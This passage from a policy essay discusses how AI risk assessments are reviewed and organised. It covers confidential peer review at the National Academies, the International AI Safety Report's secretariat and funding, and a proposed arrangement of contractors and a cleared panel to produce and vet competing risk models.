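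The National Academies use outside reviewers but keep their comments confidential. They did not ask the nine named reviewers of the biology report to endorse its conclusions, and did not show them the final draft. One of the nine, Greg McKelvey of RAND, later co-wrote the essay arguing that general-purpose models had already increased the risk of biological weapons. The five reviewers of the cybersecurity consultation worked under similar terms. Confidentiality lets reviewers speak freely, but publishing the main objections without names would preserve that and tell readers much more.

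The *International AI Safety Report* summarises existing research instead of making its own estimate, so it can describe both sides of a dispute without settling it. This is useful background for a risk model, but a government that has to choose a safeguard still needs someone to make numerical estimates. AISI provides the report's secretariat, and the British government awarded the research institute Mila £720,000 to deliver the 2025/2026 edition, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, chaired the earlier editions.

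These designs work better together. An institute could hold the secret tests and arrange access to the AI models, and two contractors could build separate risk models from the same evidence. A panel with security clearance could then review both risk models, with the right to publish its verdict and any dissent. The government would decide which technical details to remove, but it would have to say how much it removed and why, as California already requires of developers.
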